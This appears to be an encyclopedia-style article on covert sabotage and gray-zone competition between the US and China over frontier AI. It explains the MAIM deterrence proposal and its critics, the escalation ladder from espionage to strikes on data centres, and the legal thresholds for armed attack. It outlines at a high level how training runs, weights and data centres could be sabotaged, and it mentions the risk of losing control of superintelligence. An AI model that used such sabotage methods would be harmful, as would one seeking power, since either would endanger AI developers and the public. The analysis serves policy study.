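# Covert Sabotage and Gray-Zone Competition in Scenarios of AI Rivalry

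## What covert sabotage and gray-zone competition mean

Gray-zone competition is hostile action between states that goes beyond ordinary rivalry but stops short of open armed conflict. Covert sabotage is one of its harsher forms, in which one state damages or disrupts something important to another and tries to hide its role or the fact that the damage was deliberate. In scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals are usually the United States and China, which spy on each other's most capable AI projects and sometimes sabotage them while formally at peace. This covert rivalry might continue for many years, or it might end in an agreement, one side's dominance, or war between them.

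### Five terms

The US National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) places the gray zone between peaceful relations, such as diplomacy and trade, and armed conflict. States competing in it use coercive or subversive means, violent or not, that break international norms or exploit the lack of them. For example, a government might take control of a reef its neighbours also claim by building an artificial island on it and stationing troops there, without firing a shot. Western researchers popularised the term "gray zone" in the 2010s, but the practice is much older. During the Cold War, the American diplomat George Kennan described much the same thing as "political warfare".

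The boundary between gray-zone conduct and ordinary peacetime competition is blurry. In *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?* (2024), Lukas Milevski, a strategy scholar at Leiden University, asks whether people who call Chinese conduct less than peaceful would say the same of American pressure on ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, to stop doing business with China. The question matters for AI because AI runs on advanced chips. Trade restrictions that a government announces and enforces under its own laws may count as gray-zone conduct, but they are not covert.

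Espionage means obtaining information secretly without damaging the target. An engineer who copies design files and gives them to a foreign intelligence officer commits espionage, but the firm still has its files. The Council's lexicon makes the same distinction for computer networks, where espionage leaves the target's data intact and available. Governments spy on each other even though they outlaw spying against themselves. The think tank interface cites the view that spying for national security is a grudgingly accepted state practice.

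Under the lexicon's definition, sabotage aims to cause defective production or to damage critical infrastructure or defence materials. Defective production is the part most relevant to AI. Covert sabotage can hide even the fact that it happened, as when someone quietly resets a factory machine to make parts slightly the wrong size and the manager blames wear. A cruder kind hides only who did it, as when a warehouse burns but nobody can show who lit the fire.

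An overt cyberattack uses computer networks to disrupt, degrade or destroy, and the state responsible acknowledges it. For example, a defence ministry might announce that its hackers have taken a rival's state broadcaster off the air. Armed attack is a legal term for an act that gives the victim a right to respond with force. A missile strike on another country's port is a clear example.

### When a cyber operation becomes an armed attack

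Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that "scale and effects" decide which ones qualify. Most governments therefore accept that some illegal uses of force do not entitle the victim to reply with force. The United States disagrees and holds that any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence. *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* (Lieber Institute, 2022), by the director of the Tallinn Manual project, the main expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls the American view less supportable.

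Denmark's published position treats a hack that disables air traffic control and makes planes crash as a possible armed attack, and most other states would too. States disagree about operations that do grave harm without physical damage. In the national statements that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has collected in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, France (2019) says considerable economic damage may be enough, while Finland (2020) leaves open whether even the collapse of a state's financial system would qualify. Singapore has said that a long outage of critical infrastructure might. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that there was no international consensus on this. A commentary in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, defends the strict reading, under which only death, injury or destruction on the scale of a conventional attack justifies a military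 response and financial loss never does.

State practice has done little to settle this. France said in 2019 that no state had yet classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

Governments also disagree about whether several smaller attacks can count together as one armed attack. France would count them together if the total is grave enough. The commentary in The National objects that no court has endorsed this and that it would give states a pretext for retaliation. Brazil holds that self-defence requires an attack by, or attributable to, a state. It warns that because cyber operations are hard to trace, governments could abuse the right, leading to repeated unilateral military action. A UN working group spent five years on these questions, but its July 2025 report omitted a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force because some states objected to it. Its successor,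 the Global Mechanism, began work in March 2026 with states still to decide how international law would feature in it, as Liis Vihul (2026) writes in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism*.

The Western allies' positions on the law of cyber operations have at least become more visible. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions and ten more had joined an EU declaration, according to *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, from the trade outlet ComplexDiscovery.

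Sabotage that ruins an AI model in training might waste months of its owner's work and a great deal of money without hurting anyone. On the strict reading, this is unlawful but not an armed attack, while on the French reading it could be an armed attack if the economic damage were large enough. A missile that destroys a data centre is a use of force on any reading. A saboteur who chooses the covert method therefore cannot know in advance what response the victim will claim the right to make.

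### Why states hide what they do

In U.S. usage, a covert operation is planned to conceal its sponsor's identity or let the sponsor plausibly deny involvement. A clandestine operation, by contrast, is meant to have no observable effect and to stay unknown to everyone but the people running it. Sponsors of covert operations may expect the target to notice the damage, but they are betting that no one will be able or willing to attribute it to them.

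In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied covert intervention in foreign wars from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq. He found that other major powers almost always detected it, but that hiding it from the public reduced the pressure on leaders on both sides to escalate. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* adds that rivals could take the secrecy itself as a sign that the intervention would stay limited. Victims sometimes helped conceal the intervention, as when American leaders hid their pilots' clashes with Soviet pilots in the Korean War. Carson calls this collusion, though a review in Lawfare explains that he mostly means tacit cooperation without an actual deal.

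Victims still commonly avoid naming their attackers. In August 2026 the Cyber Security Council of the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped a campaign against the country's aviation, energy and education sectors, but did not name the culprit. According to the commentary in The National, the omission was deliberate because an accusation would be legally fraught. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a government that names an attacker invites questions about how it will respond.

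How far this applies to AI is less certain. Carson's cases took place in third countries (Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan), where both powers could treat the losses as peripheral. A wrecked project at home is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI will make attacks harder to trace, that this will tempt states to attack, and that doubt about who is responsible complicates the response and raises the risk of escalation between great powers. Carson's argument depends on a victim who knows who did it and chooses to keep quiet, but a victim who doesn't know may accuse the wrong state or assume the worst of the usual suspect.

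### What a rival could steal or break

A frontier AI project is a company's or a state's effort to build the most capable AI systems. It has six parts that a rival could target.

| Part | What a thief would gain | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Research methods and know-how, through recruitment or an insider | Frighten off or harm key staff |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | A copy that the thief can run | Corrupt or delete the stored files |
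| Training run (the long computation in which a model learns its weights) | Details of the method | Degrade the result or force a restart |
| Data centres | Knowledge of their size and purpose | Damage buildings or machines |
| Power | Almost nothing | Interrupt the supply |
| Chip supply | Smuggled chips or stolen designs | Delay or block deliveries |

Stealing a model's weights lets a rival catch up but leaves the owner no worse off in absolute terms, whereas sabotaging a training run slows the owner without giving the rival any new capability. A defender who discovers an intrusion partway through may not be able to tell which is intended, because an intruder who has reached the machines training a model could be there to copy it or to corrupt it.

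Some parts of an AI effort are much more exposed than others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily find the desert compound that proponents imagine for a US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They add that a large fraction of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Advanced chip production centres on Taiwan, the subject of the most dangerous dispute between the US and China, so pressure on the chip supply may be hard to keep inside the gray zone.

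Companies lose secrets and suffer break-ins all the time, and governments mostly live with it. A rival would feel more urgency about AI because of automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully autonomous version "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labour sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

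If AI progress sped up sharply, a lead of a few months that a rival could otherwise make up might become permanent. The leading state might gain what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a strategic monopoly on power, including weapons that undo its rivals' nuclear deterrent. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone else. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, which pushes them to act before the acceleration begins. The paper uses this reasoning to derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, escalating from covert interference to strikes on data centres.

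The argument is sensitive to the numbers in the illustration, which are assumptions. If automated researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, the speed-up shrinks and so does the panic. The historical precedents are also mixed. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Still, believing that its window is closing could be enough to make a government act, and it will have to judge that from whatever intelligence its spies gather.

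### Scenarios and three readings of covert rivalry

A scenario describes in detail how the future could go, starting from stated assumptions. It is not a forecast, though its writers may think it likely. The US intelligence community's long-range *Global Trends* studies aim to prepare readers for "an array of possible futures" and not to predict a particular one, according to the ODNI's page for the *National Intelligence Council*. Scenario writers vary a few uncertain things and hold the rest steady. In AI scenarios, these are usually the speed of progress, whether people can control the systems, and how the great powers behave towards each other. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a small example, a tree of possible outcomes for an American superintelligence project. Its branches include whether the project outpaces China, whether a rival sabotages it, and whether it keeps control of its AI.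 On one path, the project pulls ahead, escapes sabotage and keeps control, and the result is escalation.

Covert competition can play three roles in a scenario of AI rivalry, and Milevski's analysis of how gray-zone confrontations end is relevant to each.

In the first, gray-zone competition is a lasting state that goes on for many years without a trend towards open war. Milevski describes a "political holding pattern" in which the issue matters too much for either side to drop but too little to fight over. Michael Vickers, a former US under secretary of defense for intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that gray-zone conflict is the dominant form of conflict among nuclear-armed great powers and is likely to remain so.

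In the second, it is a transitional stage that ends in something other than war, such as an agreement or one side's dominance. Kennan's case for containing the Soviet Union rested on the hope that, given enough time, its internal contradictions would bring it down. Milevski grants that this logic held to the end, but notes how optimistic it must have looked to people at the time.

The third is a slide to war, in which the covert rivalry itself leads to open conflict. Milevski's example is Ukraine. Russia spent the years after 2014 trying to wear down Ukraine's will to join the West, failed, concluded that time favoured its opponents, and invaded in 2022. This is only one case, and an imperfect comparison for AI rivalry, because Russia had already seized territory in 2014 and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. But automated AI research could set off the same mechanism, in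 which a power escalates because it thinks waiting will only make things worse.

A lasting state is hard to distinguish from the early years of either alternative. This reference uses its own test, which has three conditions: the intensity of hostile acts does not trend upwards, both sides prefer to stay below open conflict, and the relationship absorbs shocks.

The Council's lexicon defines escalation by frequency, duration, scale, destructiveness, visibility and geographic spread, which work well enough as a checklist for intensity. Visibility can mislead, because a run of exposed operations may only mean that defenders have got better at finding them. The National Intelligence Council's *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024) forecasts that coercion and subversion below armed conflict will probably become more frequent, diverse and damaging through 2030. If so, gray-zone conflict in general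 fails the first condition, at least for this decade. But the forecast covers everything from subversion to economic pressure, so sabotage between two particular rivals could hold steady while the rest grows.

A shock might be an exposed operation, an unintended death or a sudden leap in one side's capabilities. The relationship has absorbed the shock if hostile acts later fall back to roughly their earlier level. A rivalry that has never suffered a shock is untested and does not yet meet this condition.

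The preference for staying below open conflict is the hardest of the three conditions to observe. Official declarations are weak evidence. Restraint by a government that had a plausible case for open retaliation is better evidence, as with the Americans over Korea, but it shows only what the government wanted at the time. Milevski calls the conflict in Ukraine after 2015 mostly frozen, and an observer in 2020 might well have thought it met the first condition, but Moscow later lost patience.

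## The argument that mutual sabotage deters

The best-known argument that AI rivals will stay out of open war is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They took the name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They expect fear of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance in a similar way.

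The authors mean this both as a prediction and as advice. Oscar Delaney separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. The advice is to help bring about a world in which the US and China raise their AI capabilities slowly and together while the threat remains. The authors predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would become the default as governments recognized the danger. Several critics accept the advice but doubt the prediction.

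### What the argument assumes

The prediction needs five things to be true.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A lead of a few months could be enough to get there.
3. Rival governments understand this.
4. They can disrupt the leader's project in time.
5. The leader would rather give up its bid than fight a war over it.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defend most of these in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to their critics. On dominance, they emphasize speed more than any single weapon, because a state with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them. They say Russia would not be comforted by a promise that American superintelligence was for peaceful use.

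Peter Wildeford and Delaney question the second assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They argue that China was then only about six months behind the United States, progress was coming in manageable steps, and China could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Even allies of the country running the recursion would have a reason to object, since they would suffer too if it escaped control.

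The third assumption requires less of governments than it might seem. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and military hackers prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their jobs, and they would do so even if nobody in the cabinet had thought about superintelligence. But preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one, which would require leaders to believe that the danger was real and near.

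The fourth assumption was well supported in 2025. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily hide them underground. Laboratory security was lax, and a powerful state could have delayed supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a buried data centre would take years longer to build and cost far more, and that a well-placed insider could still damage it.

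The last assumption is about what leaders want. In Wildeford and Delaney's reconstruction, China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather slow down than fight China. These preferences are compatible, since both governments could rank their own dominance first, a stalemate second, war third and their rival's dominance last. Even with this ranking, whether either government would settle for a stalemate depends on how likely it thinks it is to win.

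### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, in which a state learns what its rival is doing and where the project is weak. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly and its developers blame their own methods. If that proves too weak, the state moves to overt cyberattacks that cause clearly deliberate damage, for example to a data centre's power or cooling. Physical strikes on data centres come after that, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

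In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that escalating in steps serves two purposes. Starting with a mild measure gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether that measure works before trying a harsher one, which matters because nobody knows in advance how well any of them will work.

The largest jump between steps comes in the middle, when the attacker stops trying to hide that there was an attack. Carson finds that secrecy takes some pressure off leaders. This applies to espionage and covert sabotage, where the victim can pretend that nothing happened. It applies poorly to a data centre that has lost power, because customers notice, and hardly at all to one hit by a missile.

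### Why preemption replaces retaliation

Under MAD, a state strikes only after someone has attacked it. The threat works because enough of its weapons would survive the first blow to devastate the attacker. Under MAIM, the threatened state has to act while its rival's project is still under way, because a rival that had finished building superintelligence might be able to disable the weapons that would punish it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would usually call much of this action preventive, since preemption in the narrow sense means striking an enemy who is about to strike you, and a training run is further from an attack than that.

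A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what is lost when retaliation goes. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike. It would gain V if the strike destroyed the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers destruction worth D. It pays I for the attempt in either case. Striking is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while waiting is worth about zero, because a state that can credibly retaliate survives by waiting. The strike pays only if V is larger than

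V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If, for illustration, I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize would have to be worth more than 102. If D doubles, the threshold rises to 202. If D stays at 100 but the chance of success falls to one in ten, it rises to 910. The incentive to start a war therefore falls as the war becomes more destructive and the enemy's weapons become better protected.

The model has no such restraint in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at every kind of mental work. A state that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, since its rival may cause one anyway. The harm from a catastrophe counts equally against racing and waiting, so it does not affect the choice between them. Leaders could agree that AGI might kill everyone and still find it rational to race.

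Sabotage could restore a different kind of restraint on racing. If rivals disable only the projects that race, racing carries a risk that waiting does not. This is the strongest theoretical argument for MAIM, but how much the risk slows anyone depends on how reliably the sabotage works.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", so they treat it as a transitional stage, one of the three readings of covert rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to last some years, until states can replace it with a form of deterrence that each side can verify. They mention confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, and the inspectors' findings could eventually supplement what spies learn. The threat of sabotage would remain, to enforce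 the states' agreements. States could then develop AI more slowly and with less fear of a surprise.

Abecassis finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, because without inspections a state can't tell whether its rival has done anything to justify the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process starts with espionage, which requires no permission, and that verification grows from there. This solves the problem only if spies can learn enough to make the first threats believable.

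Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but probably couldn't halt it permanently. AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which nobody can stop by attacking a building. With enough of these improvements, and better ways to spread training over many sites, developers would no longer need huge data centres to pass the present frontier, so there would be little left to sabotage. They add that escalation becomes plausible if the rivals haven't made themselves less threatening to one another in the meantime. On this view, negotiators would have to finish an inspection regime while there are still targets to sabotage.

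The years gained are valuable because researchers could use them to make AI systems safer. But some of that time might go to other work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that governments in a long standoff would want AI systems that are good at defeating an adversary, and that such systems may be more inclined to seek power. They can't say whether this effect would be larger than the gain in safety.

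### Seeing a rival's progress

To sabotage a project before it reaches superintelligence, a state has to know how close the project is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could know this reliably, because governments can count chips and watch data centres but may miss a new algorithm. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American models.

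Speed is another difficulty, because a laboratory might use a breakthrough before a rival's analysts had understood the first reports of it. The work is also spread across more laboratories and sites than spies can watch. Spying is itself provocative, because an agent with enough access to judge a model's abilities may also have enough to steal it.

A state can mistake a harmless project for a threat or miss a real threat. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, American analysts concluding that it is racing ahead, and Washington sabotaging a project that threatened nobody. Or the Americans might miss a new model design until it is too late. If leaders believe that missing a real threat would be fatal, they will accept a good deal of risk of attacking a harmless project. Each side can also work out that the other is thinking this way, which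 gives it a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that without cooperation, rational states would escalate anyway, and that MAIM at least offers communication and inspections.

This is a fair defence of the proposal compared with an unmanaged race. But it does not show that the rivalry would stay covert, and anyone who makes it comes close to conceding Arnold's point on that question. It also leaves out a way the threat makes matters worse, which is that a project expecting sabotage has more reason to hide its location, understate its progress and mislead foreign spies. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

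### Drawing the line

A threat can deter only if the target knows what will trigger it. Abecassis draws seven conditions from the research on deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing the red line. The threatening state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it, and must be both able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the target's leaders must take harms and gains into account.

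Abecassis thinks the red line is already a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks's example of a line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a recursion might go too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. A recursion also has no obvious starting point, because companies give AI a larger share of the research every few months and each step looks much like the one before. Strategists call this salami slicing, a term familiar from territorial disputes in which a state takes a little at a time, never enough to justify a war.

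Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a foreign government would have to track a model's abilities from outside. A model that a company trains to write ordinary software will probably also be better at designing AI. Developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they can keep improving it after training ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, an early and limited act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone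 too far.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because vague lines work best for acts that are easy to see. Everyone would notice a blackout immediately, so an attacker has to worry about crossing the line even if its exact position is unclear. A company could pass from AI-assisted research to fully automated research without an outsider being able to name the month. Abecassis's preferred lines, such as limits on advanced chip-making or on how much computing power anyone gathers in one place, would be easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines. Their remaining disagreement is about whether the world could wait until AI is close to automating its own research before anyone enforced a limit.

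### Sabotage without an author

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, warning of the attack, certainty about the attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They call the other three doubtful, including the near-certainty that a counterstrike will succeed. Owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. AI may also make attribution harder by imitating another country's hackers.

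Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this applies the wrong test. Under MAD, a state must know who attacked it in order to retaliate. Under MAIM, states sabotage a project because of what the project is, and an owner who fears losing months of work will be cautious whoever the saboteur might be.

Proponents are right that anonymous sabotage can raise the expected cost of a project. But they also argue that early sabotage could communicate red lines, and an anonymous act does this poorly. The victim of a mysteriously bad training run may not realise it was sabotaged. If it does, it still doesn't know who was responsible or what it would have to stop doing. A state has trouble hiding its role while making its warning clear. This matters most on the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder, where the argument needs signals that are discreet and easy to send. A private message between intelligence chiefs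 would help, but the saboteur could then no longer deny the act to the target state, the audience that matters most.

A more serious weakness is that sabotage is unreliable. Abecassis observes that developers closely monitor a model's performance during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware have to reach many machines of different makes that belong to different owners. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotage each other's projects, which leads to a stable pattern in which both continue at a reduced speed. He admits that the sample is limited, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted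 AI development.

That pattern looks like lasting covert rivalry, which MAIM was not meant to produce. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because the threat would make a rival spend on defence and push it towards less dangerous methods. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, because a slowed rival could still reach superintelligence later.

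### Whether the threat would deter or provoke

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that anyone would dare to carry out the threat of sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to show that vague threats work. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it may well deter attacks on data centres too, at least those severe enough to matter.

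Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised two further objections in 2025. One is that a state with poor intelligence might attack a rival's project too early and start an unnecessary conflict. The other is that the threat might fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival maim it, so it has little reason to stop.

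An example with invented numbers shows how strong this second objection is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it first, finishing the project costs 2, and sabotage defeats the project with probability q. If stopping is worth nothing, continuing is better unless q exceeds 98 per cent, and no one thinks sabotage is that reliable.

The threatening state can improve its chances by adding a punishment. If a failed bid also brings retaliation that inflicts a loss of 100, the other side should stop once q exceeds 49 per cent. But punishment that severe means attacking targets other than the project, which is the highest level of escalation. Alternatively, if a halt came with a believable assurance that the rival had halted too, and that assurance were worth 40, sabotage would have to succeed only 58 per cent of the time. A verified agreement lowers the required success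 rate nearly as much as severe punishment does, without the escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome this, since they call deterrence a path to cooperation. They doubt that any state expecting a firm response would press on whatever the consequences. If one did, while hardening its project and refusing to talk, they say other states would have proof of hostile intent and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

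They also reject the charge, which they attribute to the RAND authors, that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, bidding for total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage is a kind of self-defence. They expect opinion to shift in their favour as governments grasp what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. International law has not yet changed, and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack even on the broad American view of self-defence. Under current law, a state that bombed a data centre to stop the training would be the one that had used force, whatever reasons it gave, and its victim would have the better claim to self-defence.

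Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about premature attacks as they answer Arnold, by saying that the danger comes from superintelligence, not from MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme of its own, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them. This concession implies that the possibility of disruption and theft keeps such a country from going to war.

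### What happens when a project hardens

Hardening is a problem for MAIM because it blocks those mild forms of sabotage first. Isolated networks, stricter staff vetting and better monitoring stop thieves, spies and quiet saboteurs but do little against a missile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve sharply as the stakes rise, especially once governments back the projects. A developer might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, and AI-assisted surveillance could make it harder to place an agent inside. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they call dangerously unstable. They give the example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival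 has begun to hide its work. To preserve deterrence, the state considers firing on the site and risks a nuclear war over a mistake.

Their argument holds even without perfect security, as long as one worried state lacks the skill to get in or can do too little covert damage to matter. They note that even in wars between countries with capable hackers, cyberattacks with severe and well-aimed effects have been rather rare. Some states may already lack effective options in the middle of the escalation ladder.

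*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, advises states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. That advice is sensible but hard to follow. A company that isolates its network to keep out criminals also keeps out the rival's intelligence service, and the rival can't tell from abroad which was the motive. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this is risky, but they say it would keep open the possibility of winning and isn't obviously more dangerous than MAIM without clear rules.

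Better protection against theft has the less obvious drawback of making sabotage more attractive. Someone defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Here it counts as espionage, but it does narrow the gap. A state that can copy its rival's best model every few months has less reason to sabotage it. Once the copying stops, that state has more reason to, even as sabotage becomes harder.

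### A constructed example of delay

In an example with invented numbers, one state sabotages another's AI project every eight months, and each operation destroys four months of progress, so the project advances at half speed. Both governments might tolerate this for years, much as the teams do in Abecassis's exercises.

Then the target hardens its project, and the saboteur needs sixteen months to prepare each operation. The project now loses four of every sixteen months of work, so it advances at three-quarters speed. If reaching fully automated research would take two years undisturbed, it now takes two years and eight months instead of four years.

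To slow the project to half speed again, the saboteur has to delay it by eight months with each operation. If the project hardens again and the interval between operations doubles to thirty-two months, each operation has to delay it by sixteen months.

| Months between operations | Speed if each costs four months | Time to finish two years' work | Loss per operation needed to hold the project at half speed |
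|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One half | 48 months | 4 months |
| 16 | Three quarters | 32 months | 8 months |
| 32 | Seven eighths | About 27 months | 16 months |

Larger losses generally require cruder methods. When someone quietly spoils a training run, the developers lose the work done since their last good copy, and careful developers keep many copies. Taking away eight months of work this way is difficult, and taking away sixteen is harder still. Destroying machines or cutting the power for a long time could do it, but everyone would know. The saboteur would then have moved from covert sabotage to overt attack, even though its goal was still only to hold its rival to the speed the saboteur had already got used to.

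The timing makes the temptation worse. Suppose the last stage, the recursion, would take six months. If it begins at a random point in the saboteur's cycle, a saboteur that mounts an operation every eight months has a 75 per cent chance of landing one during the recursion. With an operation every sixteen months, the chance falls to 37.5 per cent. The saboteur might respond by striking before the recursion starts, on weaker evidence. Or it might keep a weapon ready that it can use within days, which is more likely to be a missile than an infiltration that takes more than a year to prepare.

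Hardening slows a project, which works in MAIM's favour. If the new security rules slow daily work by a quarter, the project makes only twelve months of progress in sixteen. Sabotage then takes away four of those twelve, and the project is back at half speed. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on something like this when they say that defending a project trades off heavily with competitiveness. A company in a close commercial race might well decide against hardening, but a government that had taken over the project and saw it as a matter of national survival would probably accept the delay.

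### Which assumptions stability depends on

MAIM could still deter despite several of the faults its critics have found. Vague red lines and uncertain attribution make the threat less clear, but an unclear threat can still frighten people, and intelligence agencies have other ways to pass on a warning. MAIM could also have some effect without every leader accepting the full theory of superintelligence, as long as the people in charge of both projects expect trouble if they go too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do point to a danger, familiar from nuclear crises, that someone doesn't get the warning.

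Mutual sabotage is much less likely to deter if covert methods stop working. While a state can slow its rival cheaply and in secret, it can wait for better information, and its leaders have an option short of open attack when advisers demand action. Without covert sabotage, the state must either accept its rival's lead or attack openly. The assumption that covert sabotage works is also the one most likely to stop being true. It held in 2025 partly because laboratories were careless, and better security and the spread of AI training over many sites would both weaken it.

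Stability also depends on whether a state gains anything by stopping. If its rival would go ahead anyway, sabotage would have to be nearly certain to deter it. Stability therefore depends heavily on verifying that both sides have stopped, which requires an agreement that does not exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* is right that fear of sabotage could push states towards one. But they would have to reach it while covert sabotage still worked, and hardening its own projects is the easier response for either government to make alone.

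The belief that superintelligence means dominance would make a state willing to risk war by attacking a rival's project, which makes the threat credible, but the same belief would make the rival press on regardless. Abecassis thinks the prize is too large for delay alone to deter a determined government. A smaller prize would make stopping easier to accept, but it would also give other states less reason to make threats.

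Some of the RAND researchers have since looked for ways to weaken that belief. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Drawing on what steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that being first would matter less and the United States could keep developing its technology. A country that expects to ride out a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the data centre where it might happen. But nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so no government can be sure that its preparations are good enough, and a rival that sees them may think the country is hardening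 itself for a race.

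## Sabotage and escalation in the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence in which China steals from the leading American AI project and each country tries to sabotage the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They invented two companies, OpenBrain as the leading American developer and DeepCent as the leading Chinese one, and wrote two endings that diverge in October 2027. They meant the scenario as a prediction and recommend neither ending.

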